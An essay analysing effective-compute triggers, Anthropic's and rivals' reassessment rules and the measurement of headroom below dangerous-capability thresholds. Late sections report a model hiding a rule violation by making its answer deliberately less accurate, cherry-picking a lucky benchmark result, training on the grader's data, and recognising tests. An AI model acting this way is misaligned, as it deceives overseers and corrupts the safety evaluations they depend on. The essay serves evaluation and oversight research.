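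More recent estimates are still patchy. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) found that letting models look things up in their own training data while answering was worth about a fivefold increase in compute on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Anthropic has informally estimated all post-training progress at about threefold a year, but Epoch AI notes that it gave no reasoning. Epoch AI also says that none of the estimates in its own review fully captures post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute they use for it.

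The measure can't be applied to some agents. A bare language model can't run code or browse the web, so no amount of training compute would let it match an agent that can. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agents with each other instead, but they had little data for this.

### Computation spent on answering

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which takes extra computation with each use. Epoch AI credits early reasoning models with roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on tests such as MATH and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A measurement taken during pretraining misses this gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out that developers increased reinforcement learning and answering time within the same few months, so the gain is hard to isolate afterwards.

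The size of the gain depends on how much compute the user devotes to each answer. AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, generated many candidate programs and picked the best. Davidson and colleagues found that a small version given a million attempts per problem beat a version with about 100 times its training compute given a thousand attempts. A model's effective compute therefore varies with the compute used to answer, and a developer that reports only one figure should state how much was used.

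This complicates a safety test, because an attacker chooses how much computation to use. The computation needed for a given result is also falling quickly. Tadepalli cites an estimate, based on the prices of open models, that it falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year for a fixed score on GPQA. At that rate, an attacker using the latest open models would need about a tenth of the computation after two years.

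Developers also have to divide their chips among pretraining, post-training and running models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that over the preceding year this trade-off had not favoured pretraining. If that continues, a measure based on pretraining will miss a growing share of progress.

### Extrapolating from the baseline

If the largest baseline model in the worked example used 10^24 FLOP, the developer had to extend the curve more than ninefold to estimate the new model's effective compute. Other comparisons require much more extrapolation. Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple line to PaLM's scores on MATH and estimated that fine-tuning plus a majority vote over many answers improved scores as much as a 1.2-million-fold increase in compute would. They considered some of their estimates implausible and concluded that the line probably didn't describe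 how scores actually grow.

Sparse data can produce even stranger estimates. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that if this were a trend, compute efficiency would be improving by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, each year.

A deeper problem with long extrapolations is that some improvements are worth more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older type of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extended the two curves to the scale of 2023 models and estimated a 352-fold advantage for even an early Transformer trained on the old 2020 advice. The largest LSTM runs were about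 five orders of magnitude smaller than the 2023 models, so this estimate is itself a long extrapolation.

Because of this effect, the rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large models with a newer design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the new models are more efficient than those by a constant factor of two. A developer that replaces its baseline between two tests could therefore report faster or slower progress without any change in its models.

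*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contains a similar warning. Capability rose much less with training compute in the Llama 3.1 models than in Meta's two earlier Llama families, so the same gain in capability would convert into a much larger increase in effective compute if Llama 3.1 were the baseline.

These problems are worst for claims about a decade of progress. A retesting rule compares a new model with the last one the developer fully tested, and the gap between them is usually much smaller. If the developer keeps a recent baseline and trains some of its models at nearly the same scale, the error from extrapolation should be modest, although the errors from task choice and answering time remain.

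### What effective compute can show about a dangerous ability

Effective compute can show that a model has improved enough on the chosen tasks to make the last safety assessment out of date. Measuring it takes few resources, and Anthropic planned to do so during pretraining, before there is a finished model for experts to question. But the measurement can't show whether the model could help someone grow a virus or break into a power company's network.

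To make that connection, a developer has to plot results on a dangerous-capability test against effective compute for several models and estimate where the curve meets the capability threshold. This is possible for an ability that improves gradually, but not when every model so far has scored zero, because those scores give no trend to extrapolate.

Past rates of progress may also be misleading for an ability that no model yet has. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network, fell 44-fold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cautions that efficiency may often improve faster before an ability first appears, because the breakthroughs behind it can replace methods that would have needed impractical amounts of compute. Measurements that start with the first success, like this one, leave out those earlier gains, so they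 could make a new danger look further away than it is.

A dangerous skill can also improve without much change in general performance. In 2023, researchers connected a language model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals. This let the model do more in a laboratory but did not make it better at predicting text. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* recommends measuring such gains directly on benchmarks for dangerous abilities, because an average over ordinary tasks may not reveal them.

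## Reassessment after a set increase in effective compute

A developer can use even a rough estimate of effective compute to decide when its last safety assessment has gone out of date. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic set its trigger for reassessment at a fourfold increase, OpenAI at twofold and Google DeepMind at sixfold. All three have since dropped their numbers, though Anthropic kept its number longest, until February 2026.

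### Anthropic's preliminary check

The last version of the rule is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The company first ran a cheaper preliminary check to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a full assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model had gained at least fourfold in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains.
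- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other work on elicitation had accumulated.

The second condition covered gains made after pretraining, which Anthropic measured in calendar time, so in practice it was a six-month deadline. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. If neither condition applied and the officer saw no reason for an assessment, Anthropic did no further testing.

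Anthropic measures the increase in effective compute from the last model it fully assessed. Suppose it fully assesses a model at 100 units and then builds models at 160, 250 and 410 units (invented figures). Each step is about 1.6-fold, but the last model uses 4.1 times the effective compute of the assessed model, so it needs a full assessment. If Anthropic compared each model with its immediate predecessor, it could keep increasing effective compute in small steps without ever triggering a full assessment.

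A developer that measured only finished models could go from 100 units of effective compute to 1,000 in one step and run a single assessment at the end. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, so it would detect the fourfold increase while the model was still in training.

### What followed when a model met the condition

A comprehensive assessment had four parts. Anthropic had to map the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out. For this it tested versions of the model without safety training, which can hide a model's abilities. Finally, staff informally forecast how much the results would rise before the next round with further training and better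 elicitation. The company aimed to finish the assessment and decide what to do within about a month of the trigger.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below the capability thresholds. They had to allow for some improvement after the tests, because a customer might fine-tune the model or a thief might steal and improve it. If they couldn't show this, Anthropic treated the model as though it had crossed a threshold. The company accepted that it could end up treating models this way for a long time, even though nobody had shown that they were close to a threshold.

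A fourfold increase in effective compute triggered the same assessment whether the previous model had been far below a threshold or just under it. The one exception was that if an assessment found a model "just barely below" the threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger protections were in place. This adjustment was sensible, but Anthropic made it optional and did not define "just barely".

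Anthropic also used effective compute to limit training. If a model needed the stricter security standard and Anthropic had not yet implemented it, the company promised not to train any other model with equal or greater effective compute. It would monitor models during pretraining and pause if one reached the first model's level. A developer can follow this rule without knowing where the threshold lies, because it only has to compare the effective compute of two of its own models.

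### The twofold and sixfold rules

OpenAI's written rule was the strictest. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023, the company planned to test often enough to catch any significant change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI removed the doubling trigger in the second version, in April 2025. It now mainly assesses frontier models it plans to release and updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

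Google DeepMind's sixfold rule lasted only from May 2024 to February 2025.

A smaller multiple gives earlier notice but requires more assessments. As effective compute rises a hundredfold, a developer runs six assessments under a twofold rule, three under a fourfold rule and two under a sixfold rule. Anthropic's fourfold rule was a compromise between the other two. None of the companies published a calculation to justify its multiple.

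### Turning a multiple into months

How long a trigger takes to go off depends on the speed of progress. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, it grows by a factor of g^t in t years. Setting this equal to the trigger's multiple, K, and solving for t gives the interval:

t = ln K ÷ ln g

The table uses three growth rates. Two come from an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), where normal progress is ninefold a year, from a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency. Doubling the rate of progress makes it 81-fold a year, because two years' growth (9 × 9) then happens in one. The middle rate, 35-fold, is Anthropic's rough estimate of the real average between 2018 and 2024.

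| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to 2x | Time to 4x | Time to 6x | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 3x |
| 35x | 2.3 months | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 5.9x |
| 81x | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 9x |

A compute trigger goes off sooner when progress quickens. If the pace doubles, the time between tests halves, and the developer doesn't have to notice the change or agree on its cause. A calendar trigger keeps the same interval, so faster progress means more growth between tests. For a company that tests every six months, effective compute grows threefold between tests if the annual growth is ninefold, and ninefold if it is 81-fold. When progress slows, a calendar trigger forces tests on models that have hardly changed.

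Anthropic set both a compute trigger and a six-month deadline for reassessment, and whichever came first decided the date. The compute trigger, a fourfold increase in effective compute, comes first only if growth exceeds 16-fold a year. Anthropic defined effective compute for pretrained models, and its estimates of 4.2-fold annual growth in compute and 2.8-fold from better algorithms multiply to about 12-fold. At that rate a fourfold increase takes almost seven months, so the deadline comes first. Anthropic's overall estimate of 35-fold, which would put the compute trigger ahead by more than a month, also includes a threefold gain from post-training.

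On the company's own figures, the six-month deadline would normally have come before the compute trigger, which was a backup for periods of unusually fast progress. If pretraining had started to improve twice as fast, the trigger would have gone off after about three and a half months.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the pace of improvement from the time between triggers. If a developer's models gain fourfold in effective compute in 7.6 months, they are improving ninefold a year, and if the next fourfold gain takes 3.8 months, the pace has doubled. A company that published the date of each trigger would therefore let outsiders roughly estimate its pace without any extra tests. The estimate would have all the errors of effective compute, including those from changing the baseline or the mix of tasks, so a modest change in the interval would mean little, but a halving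 would be worth investigating.

Frequent triggers put pressure on evaluators. With month-long assessments and 81-fold growth, they would spend one month of every 3.8 on a full assessment, leaving less time to build harder tests as models outgrew the old ones.

### The buffer that Anthropic could not measure

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was stricter than the one in force in 2025. It required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. It also required a sixfold safety buffer.

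Because the buffer was wider than the interval between tests, it left a margin. If a model passed the warning point just after one test, its effective compute would increase at most fourfold by the next, leaving a further 1.5-fold increase before it reached the end of the buffer. That margin lasts 2.2 months at ninefold growth and 1.1 months at 81-fold growth, about enough for a month of testing. Google DeepMind's buffer and interval were both sixfold, which left no margin.

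It was hard to show that a buffer existed, because evaluators can't test a model that nobody has trained and have to extrapolate. Suppose that three models score 5%, 10% and 20% on a test of a dangerous skill, each with four times the effective compute of the one before, and that experts put the threshold at 60% (these figures are also invented). If the score keeps doubling with every fourfold increase, a further sixfold increase brings it to about 49%, and the buffer holds. If the score starts to triple instead, the same increase brings it to about 83%, which is past the threshold, so there was no buffer. Evaluators can't rule out the second case from three results, and the 60% threshold is itself a judgement.

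In October 2024, Anthropic reported on how well it had followed the policy in its first year. It had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not produce confident predictions, so staff had relied on observation and rough estimates. The company believed this posed little risk while capabilities were rising smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later.

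The same account covered the missing elicitation techniques and the round of tests that finished three days after the three-month limit. Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomous work without first amending the policy, though the policy arguably required an amendment. The company judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe.

Three days' delay matters very little, and a better test is worth a small breach of procedure. The missing buffer is more serious, because a developer that can't tell how far away the threshold is can't tell whether a fourfold interval is short enough. The assumption of smooth progress is also weaker than it was. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models.

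### A longer interval and no buffer

In the second version of its policy, issued with this account, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger, doubled the calendar interval to six months and removed the buffer.

Anthropic lengthened the interval to avoid rushed tests. It said it dropped the buffer because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. The informal forecasts in the full assessment replaced it. Anthropic also dropped a rule that fixed the effort spent on elicitation at 1% of compute, because new research can quickly make a specific method out of date.

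SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, called the new version a step backwards and lowered Anthropic's rating. It objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and measures with general descriptions, and that outsiders now had to trust the company's judgement instead of checking its commitments.

SaferAI had a point about the policy as a whole, but the sixfold buffer was harder to check than it looked. If Anthropic could not establish the buffer with full access to its own models, nobody outside could have verified it. Keeping the number would have given readers false confidence. A published forecast with an error range would have been a better replacement, because people could have judged the company's forecasting by comparing it with the next set of results.

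The longer, six-month interval is harder to defend. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, it grows 2.4-fold in three months, or 3.3-fold with a month added for testing, which would have fitted comfortably inside the old buffer. In six months it grows 5.9-fold, or about eightfold with the month of testing, which would have exceeded the old buffer. The conflict never appeared in the policy because Anthropic removed the buffer in the same revision.

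In Anthropic's defence, the calendar clause existed to catch post-training gains, and the compute trigger covered the rest. The company estimates that post-training gains are threefold a year, which works out to 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six, so the move from three-month to six-month testing looks small. But the threefold estimate is an average. A jump like the arrival of reasoning models could occur between two six-month tests without setting off either trigger, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer chose to step in.

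### Risk Reports since February 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic was using a looser comparison alongside the fourfold rule. It had promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model that was clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February. The company admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

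Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The third version has no fourfold trigger, no preliminary check and no other multiple of compute. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' capabilities, the protections around them and its view of the remaining risk.

The rules on timing now stand as they are in version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026 and the latest to date. Each report covers the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It includes every publicly released model, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis in two situations:

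- It releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than all those whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

The new rule does not define "significantly". It also lets any public analysis reset the starting point for comparison, including one in a system card, the document that Anthropic issues with a new model. Under the old rule, only a comprehensive assessment could do so. In the earlier example of models at 160, 250 and 410 units, a brief analysis in each system card might keep every step below "significantly more capable".

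Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and because the overall risk also depends on what other developers do. Neither is a reason to stop counting effective compute. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic describes the third version only as a comprehensive rewrite and gives no separate reason for dropping the multiple. The most likely explanation is the measure's weaknesses, since the company had called effective compute an open research question from the start.

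GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. This is a good argument for removing the sixfold buffer, which Anthropic had been unable to establish. It is less convincing for removing the fourfold trigger, because Anthropic's own list of lapses in 2024 included a missed deadline and a missing buffer, but no failure to test after a fourfold increase.

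### What Anthropic's new schedule gained

The reports contain more than the old rule required Anthropic to publish. Under version 2.2, the company released summaries of its assessments when it deployed a model and expected to update its published plans at least every six to twelve months. It now publishes the full reports, apart from redactions, at least twice a year. The second report, from 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) highlighted the disclosure that the company had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which the public would not otherwise have known.

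Some of the most important findings had nothing to do with a rise in capability. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months in Anthropic's exchanges with contractors. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, Anthropic revised its earlier verdict on chemical and biological weapons for the worse as a result. Evaluators could have tested the models after every doubling of effective compute without finding this fault, because it lay in the safeguards.

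In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he had doubted the value of the reports and was wrong, because Anthropic revealed a good deal of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

### What it lost

The reporting schedule no longer responds to the pace of progress. Just before a new report comes out, the previous one can be six months old and describe models from a month before that. In those seven months, effective compute rises 3.6-fold if it grows ninefold a year, and 13-fold if it grows 81-fold a year. The faster rate matches the policy's example of a doubled pace of progress, which is part of its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Reports would therefore be most out of date in the situation that worries the company most, unless someone at Anthropic decided to publish early or judged a new model to be significantly more capable.

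Events in 2026 came close to testing this. Anthropic's August report came out nearly six months after its first and described the company's models as of 15 July. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the catastrophic risks from those models had been low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By then, almost four months had passed since 15 July, long enough for effective compute to double at ninefold annual growth or quadruple at 81-fold annual growth.

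Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in its stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. Zinner reports that an earlier amendment to the same filing had warned that the company "may imminently meet" it. The rules for extra analyses would not have required either statement, because they apply to a particular model that Anthropic has released or uses internally, not to the company's overall rate of progress. The next Risk Report is not due until February 2027.

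The old trigger would not necessarily have done better. It would have led to an assessment of a model, possibly with tests that were too easy. The security blogger notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August, and rerunning a saturated test gives the same result. Outsiders also could not have enforced the trigger unless Anthropic had published its measurements of effective compute.

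Even so, Anthropic could have kept a compute trigger alongside the new reports by publishing every six months or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, the six-month deadline would always come first, and the trigger would add only the work of measuring compute. At 81-fold growth a year, the trigger would bring each report forward to just under four months. An imprecise estimate would be good enough, because an error of a few weeks in a report's date does little harm, though the same error in a safety buffer might do more.

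Anthropic now treats the speed of AI development as a matter for separate rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a policy framework on how fast development should proceed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed that legislation set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

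## Measuring the headroom left below a threshold

Anthropic's 2025 policy let the Responsible Scaling Officer set a lower cap on growth in effective compute when a model was barely below a capability threshold. To choose a sensible cap, the officer would need to know the model's headroom. For example, if doubling effective compute would bring the model to the threshold, the cap would have to be below twofold.

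Headroom is a subtraction:

H = T − M

Headroom is T − M, where T is the threshold and M is the model's measured capability. The subtraction only works if both are on the same scale, and usually they aren't. M is a test score, while T is a written description, such as giving "significant help" or replacing researchers, so someone has to decide which score matches the description.

The threshold and the model's ability are both uncertain. If experts place the threshold between 55% and 70% on a test, and the model's real ability is between 45% and 52% (invented figures), the headroom could be anywhere from 3 to 25 points.

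Part of the headroom also has to cover improvements that a customer, or someone who steals the model, might make after the test. Anthropic conceded in its 2025 policy that the effects of such improvements were very difficult to estimate.

### Five units for the same gap

Suppose a model scores 48% on a test of a dangerous skill, and experts put the threshold at 60%. Its score has been rising by 6 points with every doubling of effective compute, and effective compute grows ninefold a year. The next test is in six months. On a separate set of tasks, the model can complete work that takes a person 10 hours, and experts would start to worry at 40 hours. The figures are invented except the ninefold growth, which is Anthropic's example of normal progress.

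| Unit | Headroom in the example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark points | 12 points | Experts can place the threshold on the test |
| Effective compute | Fourfold increase | The score keeps rising 6 points per doubling |
| Human task length | From 10 hours to 40 | Tasks that take people longer are harder for models |
| Calendar time | 7.6 months | Effective compute keeps growing ninefold a year |
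| Probability of crossing before the next test | 20% | The typical forecasting error is 3 points |

Headroom is easiest to report in benchmark points, but a point can represent different amounts of progress at different scores. Going from 90% to 95% may take far more progress than going from 50% to 55%. Measuring headroom in effective compute avoids this problem but introduces errors from fitting and extrapolating a curve.

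The time a task takes a human is a suitable measure for thresholds about automating research, because people already think of jobs in hours and weeks. But evaluators have to pay skilled people to do the tasks, which gets expensive when a task takes a week. METR has done much of this work and is running into difficulties. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

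The accuracy of headroom measured in calendar time depends on the assumed speed of progress. The probability of crossing depends on the same speed, but it also accounts for uncertainty in the forecast. In the example, the forecast for the next test is about 57.5%, just short of the threshold. If the typical error is 5 points instead of 3, the chance of crossing rises from 20% to 31%, although the headroom in points hasn't changed. The probability would be the most useful measure for someone deciding whether to start building safeguards.

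### How developers describe the distance

Developers rarely use any of these units. Google places a model in one of a few positions: below the alert threshold, above it but below the Critical Capability Level, or at a point where Google can't rule out that the model has reached that level. These positions are ordered, but they don't show how far a model is from the next one.

Anthropic describes its models' headroom qualitatively. It wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model "remains well below the capability level of our human engineers". In September it again used "well below" to compare the next version, Mythos 5.1, with its researchers and engineers. In November it announced in its stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research.

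The September wording wasn't necessarily wrong. A company can meet this threshold either by having models that could replace its research staff or by seeing a dramatic AI-driven rise in the pace of progress. "Well below" described the distance to the first condition, and the filing was about the second. If a threshold can be met in several ways, its headroom is the distance to the closest one.

For novel chemical and biological weapons, the company described its confidence instead. In June, it called its finding that Mythos 5 was below the threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Readers can't tell from this whether the model was closer to the threshold or the tests had become less informative.

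Even a statement that includes a number can obscure how much headroom is left. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Working from the private version of the same report, METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That left headroom of 0.03, so it is hard to dispute METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

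Outsiders can't easily do such calculations themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Publishing that evidence would not have settled the question, since much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

### Two cases with a number

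The best examples of measured headroom come from biology, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners in April. More than a dozen experts rated how much the model would help with a catastrophic weapon, on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic had decided in advance that a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three, would be a sign that the model might be able to help create novel weapons. Nobody gave a 4, and only two biology experts gave a 3.

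In a second trial, biologists with PhDs wrote a laboratory protocol for a known virus, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The group using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 and the group using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, so the gap to that threshold shrank from 4.8 failures to 2.5.

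Two results from trials with only 10 to 12 people per group can't support a precise trend, though they suggest rapid progress towards the mark. An earlier group using Opus 4.5, an older model, averaged 5.6 and had a day longer to finish.

By November, the scores that marked thresholds had become harder to find. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card for Mythos 5.2, quotes results from a newer exercise in which teams used the model to help write reports on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the threshold for novel weapons but complained that readers still did not know what higher number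 would have put it above.

### Anthropic's AI-research tests run out

The clearest failure to measure headroom was in Anthropic's tests of how well its models do AI research. The company used these tests to rule out danger, because a low score was good evidence that a model was safely below the threshold. Anthropic translated scores into hours of human work. In one test, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. A 4-fold speedup counts as one hour of work, a 200-fold speedup as eight hours and a 300-fold speedup as forty.

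Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. It passed the 40-hour mark on two of the three tests that have one, as the table shows. The July results are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel speedup | 190× | 399× | 449× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Time-series forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.80 | 4.55 | 5.68 | Below 5.3 (40 hours) |
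| Compiler, complex tests passed | 66% | 77% | 81% | 90% (40 hours) |
| Speedup in training a language model | 34× | 52× | 69× | Above 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Control of a four-legged robot | 21.0 | 30.9 | 31.3 | Above 12 (4 hours) |

The threshold is replacing Anthropic's research staff or doubling the pace of progress. The mark of 300 represents forty hours of work on a well-defined problem, which is far short of either, so a score of 399 does not mean that the model has exceeded the threshold by a third. While models were failing the tests, the results showed that they were at least as far from the threshold as the marks were, but once a model passed, the results showed only that it was somewhere above the marks.

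Anthropic acknowledged this and did not use the results in its April decision. It wrote that Mythos Preview exceeded the top human marks on all the tests, but the model's compiler result was nearly 13 points short. By June, Claude Mythos 5 had come within 5 points of that mark.

Anthropic also tried a harder version of the language-model test, which starts from code that is already well optimised. The mark was again 4-fold, and Opus 5 reached a 14-fold speedup. Mythos 5 reached 8-fold, so the harder test still separates one model from another, but it doesn't restore any headroom because both models exceeded the mark.

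A task from an outside tester left a little more headroom. Mythos Preview had to rediscover five insights from unpublished machine-learning research. It found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. But the task was unusually easy to check, and the model had too little time to run many experiments.

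### What staff thought of the model

Because Mythos Preview had saturated the tests, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience. Its Responsible Scaling Officer talked to employees, observed their work and concluded that Mythos Preview "does not seem close" to replacing researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and admitted that the basis for it was hard to show to outsiders.

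It published some examples of failures. In one, the model was asked to make a program faster. It ran about 160 extra experiments on identical code to try to get a lucky measurement, then recorded one outlier as a new best. A good engineer wouldn't do that, and a test that grades only the final speed would probably miss it.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding.

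If the 18 participants were a random sample of staff, one yes would be compatible with anywhere from almost none to about 27% of staff holding that opinion. The opinion may also be wrong. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall after further discussion with participants, as they had at the previous release, but it skipped the discussion this time. A company that does hold such discussions should include the people who answered no, because following up only on the yes answers can lower the count but can't raise it.

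In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier survey of this kind, from Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report depended substantially on non-public evidence, including this survey.

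The survey's question was still useful. Replacing an entry-level employee is much easier than replacing the whole research staff, so the share of people who answer yes should start to rise well before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic could ask a larger group the same question at every release and publish the trend.

Staff experience also includes things that short tests leave out. In July, Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's automated biology tests. The company then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run, after giving up on part of the goal, and none in the other. Three runs are a small sample, but an evaluator with only the automated scores would have put the two models at the same distance from the threshold.

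### Where the errors come from

Companies define thresholds in words, so a model's headroom can depend on how someone interprets them. In April the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" attackers such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts. Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this definition by making such teams more productive. It said it had meant help closer to constant access to a world-leading expert. By July the definition required a model to substitute for scarce human expertise. The new wording is clearer, but it gives existing models more headroom than a literal reading of the old wording did.

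Weak elicitation makes headroom look larger than it is. On the kernel test, Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup with standard scaffolding and a 427-fold speedup with experimental scaffolding. The first result is just under the 8-hour mark, and the second is well above the 40-hour mark. This gap is larger than the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with standard scaffolding. Outside testers of Mythos Preview's hacking ability also found that its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process and produce.

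Ordinary mistakes can also affect the measured headroom. Anthropic discovered that its evaluations had limited some models to a working memory of 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) when they could use a million. It repeated the tests on Opus 4.6, and its conclusions did not change.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported elevated levels of this awareness in Opus 5, though lower than in some other recent models. It thought this was unlikely to have seriously undermined its alignment assessment. Anthropic used real company code and realistic working environments to make its tests harder to recognise.

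A model might deliberately underperform on a test, which would make the headroom look larger than it is. An early version of Mythos Preview did something similar after it accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method. Instead of reporting this, it worked out an answer separately and reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate. It was hiding a rule violation rather than a skill, but the same behaviour in a capability test would lower the score.

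Undetected cheating has the opposite effect and makes a model look closer to the threshold than it is. In the forecasting test, Mythos Preview found the data that the grader used and trained its forecasting model on it. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the scores.

### Predicting performance on a dangerous task

A developer that could predict its models' scores would know both its current headroom and its headroom at the next test. Anthropic's 2025 policy called only for informal forecasts, which the company hoped would eventually be reliable enough to base decisions on.

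A more formal method, item response theory, comes from the design of exams. It gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, on the same scale:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number *a* sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Anthropic uses this method to combine results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks into a capability index, a single score for general capability. Evaluators can then estimate how a model would do on a test it hasn't taken. If they can place a threshold on the same scale, the headroom is the difference between the threshold and the model's score.

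Opus 5 scores 162.1 on this index, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous task has a difficulty of 170, that a is 0.15, and that experts place the threshold at a score of 50% on the task. The headroom is then 7.9 points, with a range from 2.7 to 12. The model should score 23% on the task, with a range from 14% to 40%.

The real uncertainty is larger than these intervals, because Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index on random selections of its own benchmarks, so they don't account for how the index would change with benchmarks it doesn't have. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. In April, most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, so the index was least precise for the most capable models.

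A general index can also miss differences in a specific skill. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored 162.1 and 161.3 on the index, which makes them statistically indistinguishable. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 produced 132 complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity, and a prediction based on the index alone would have overestimated its hacking ability.

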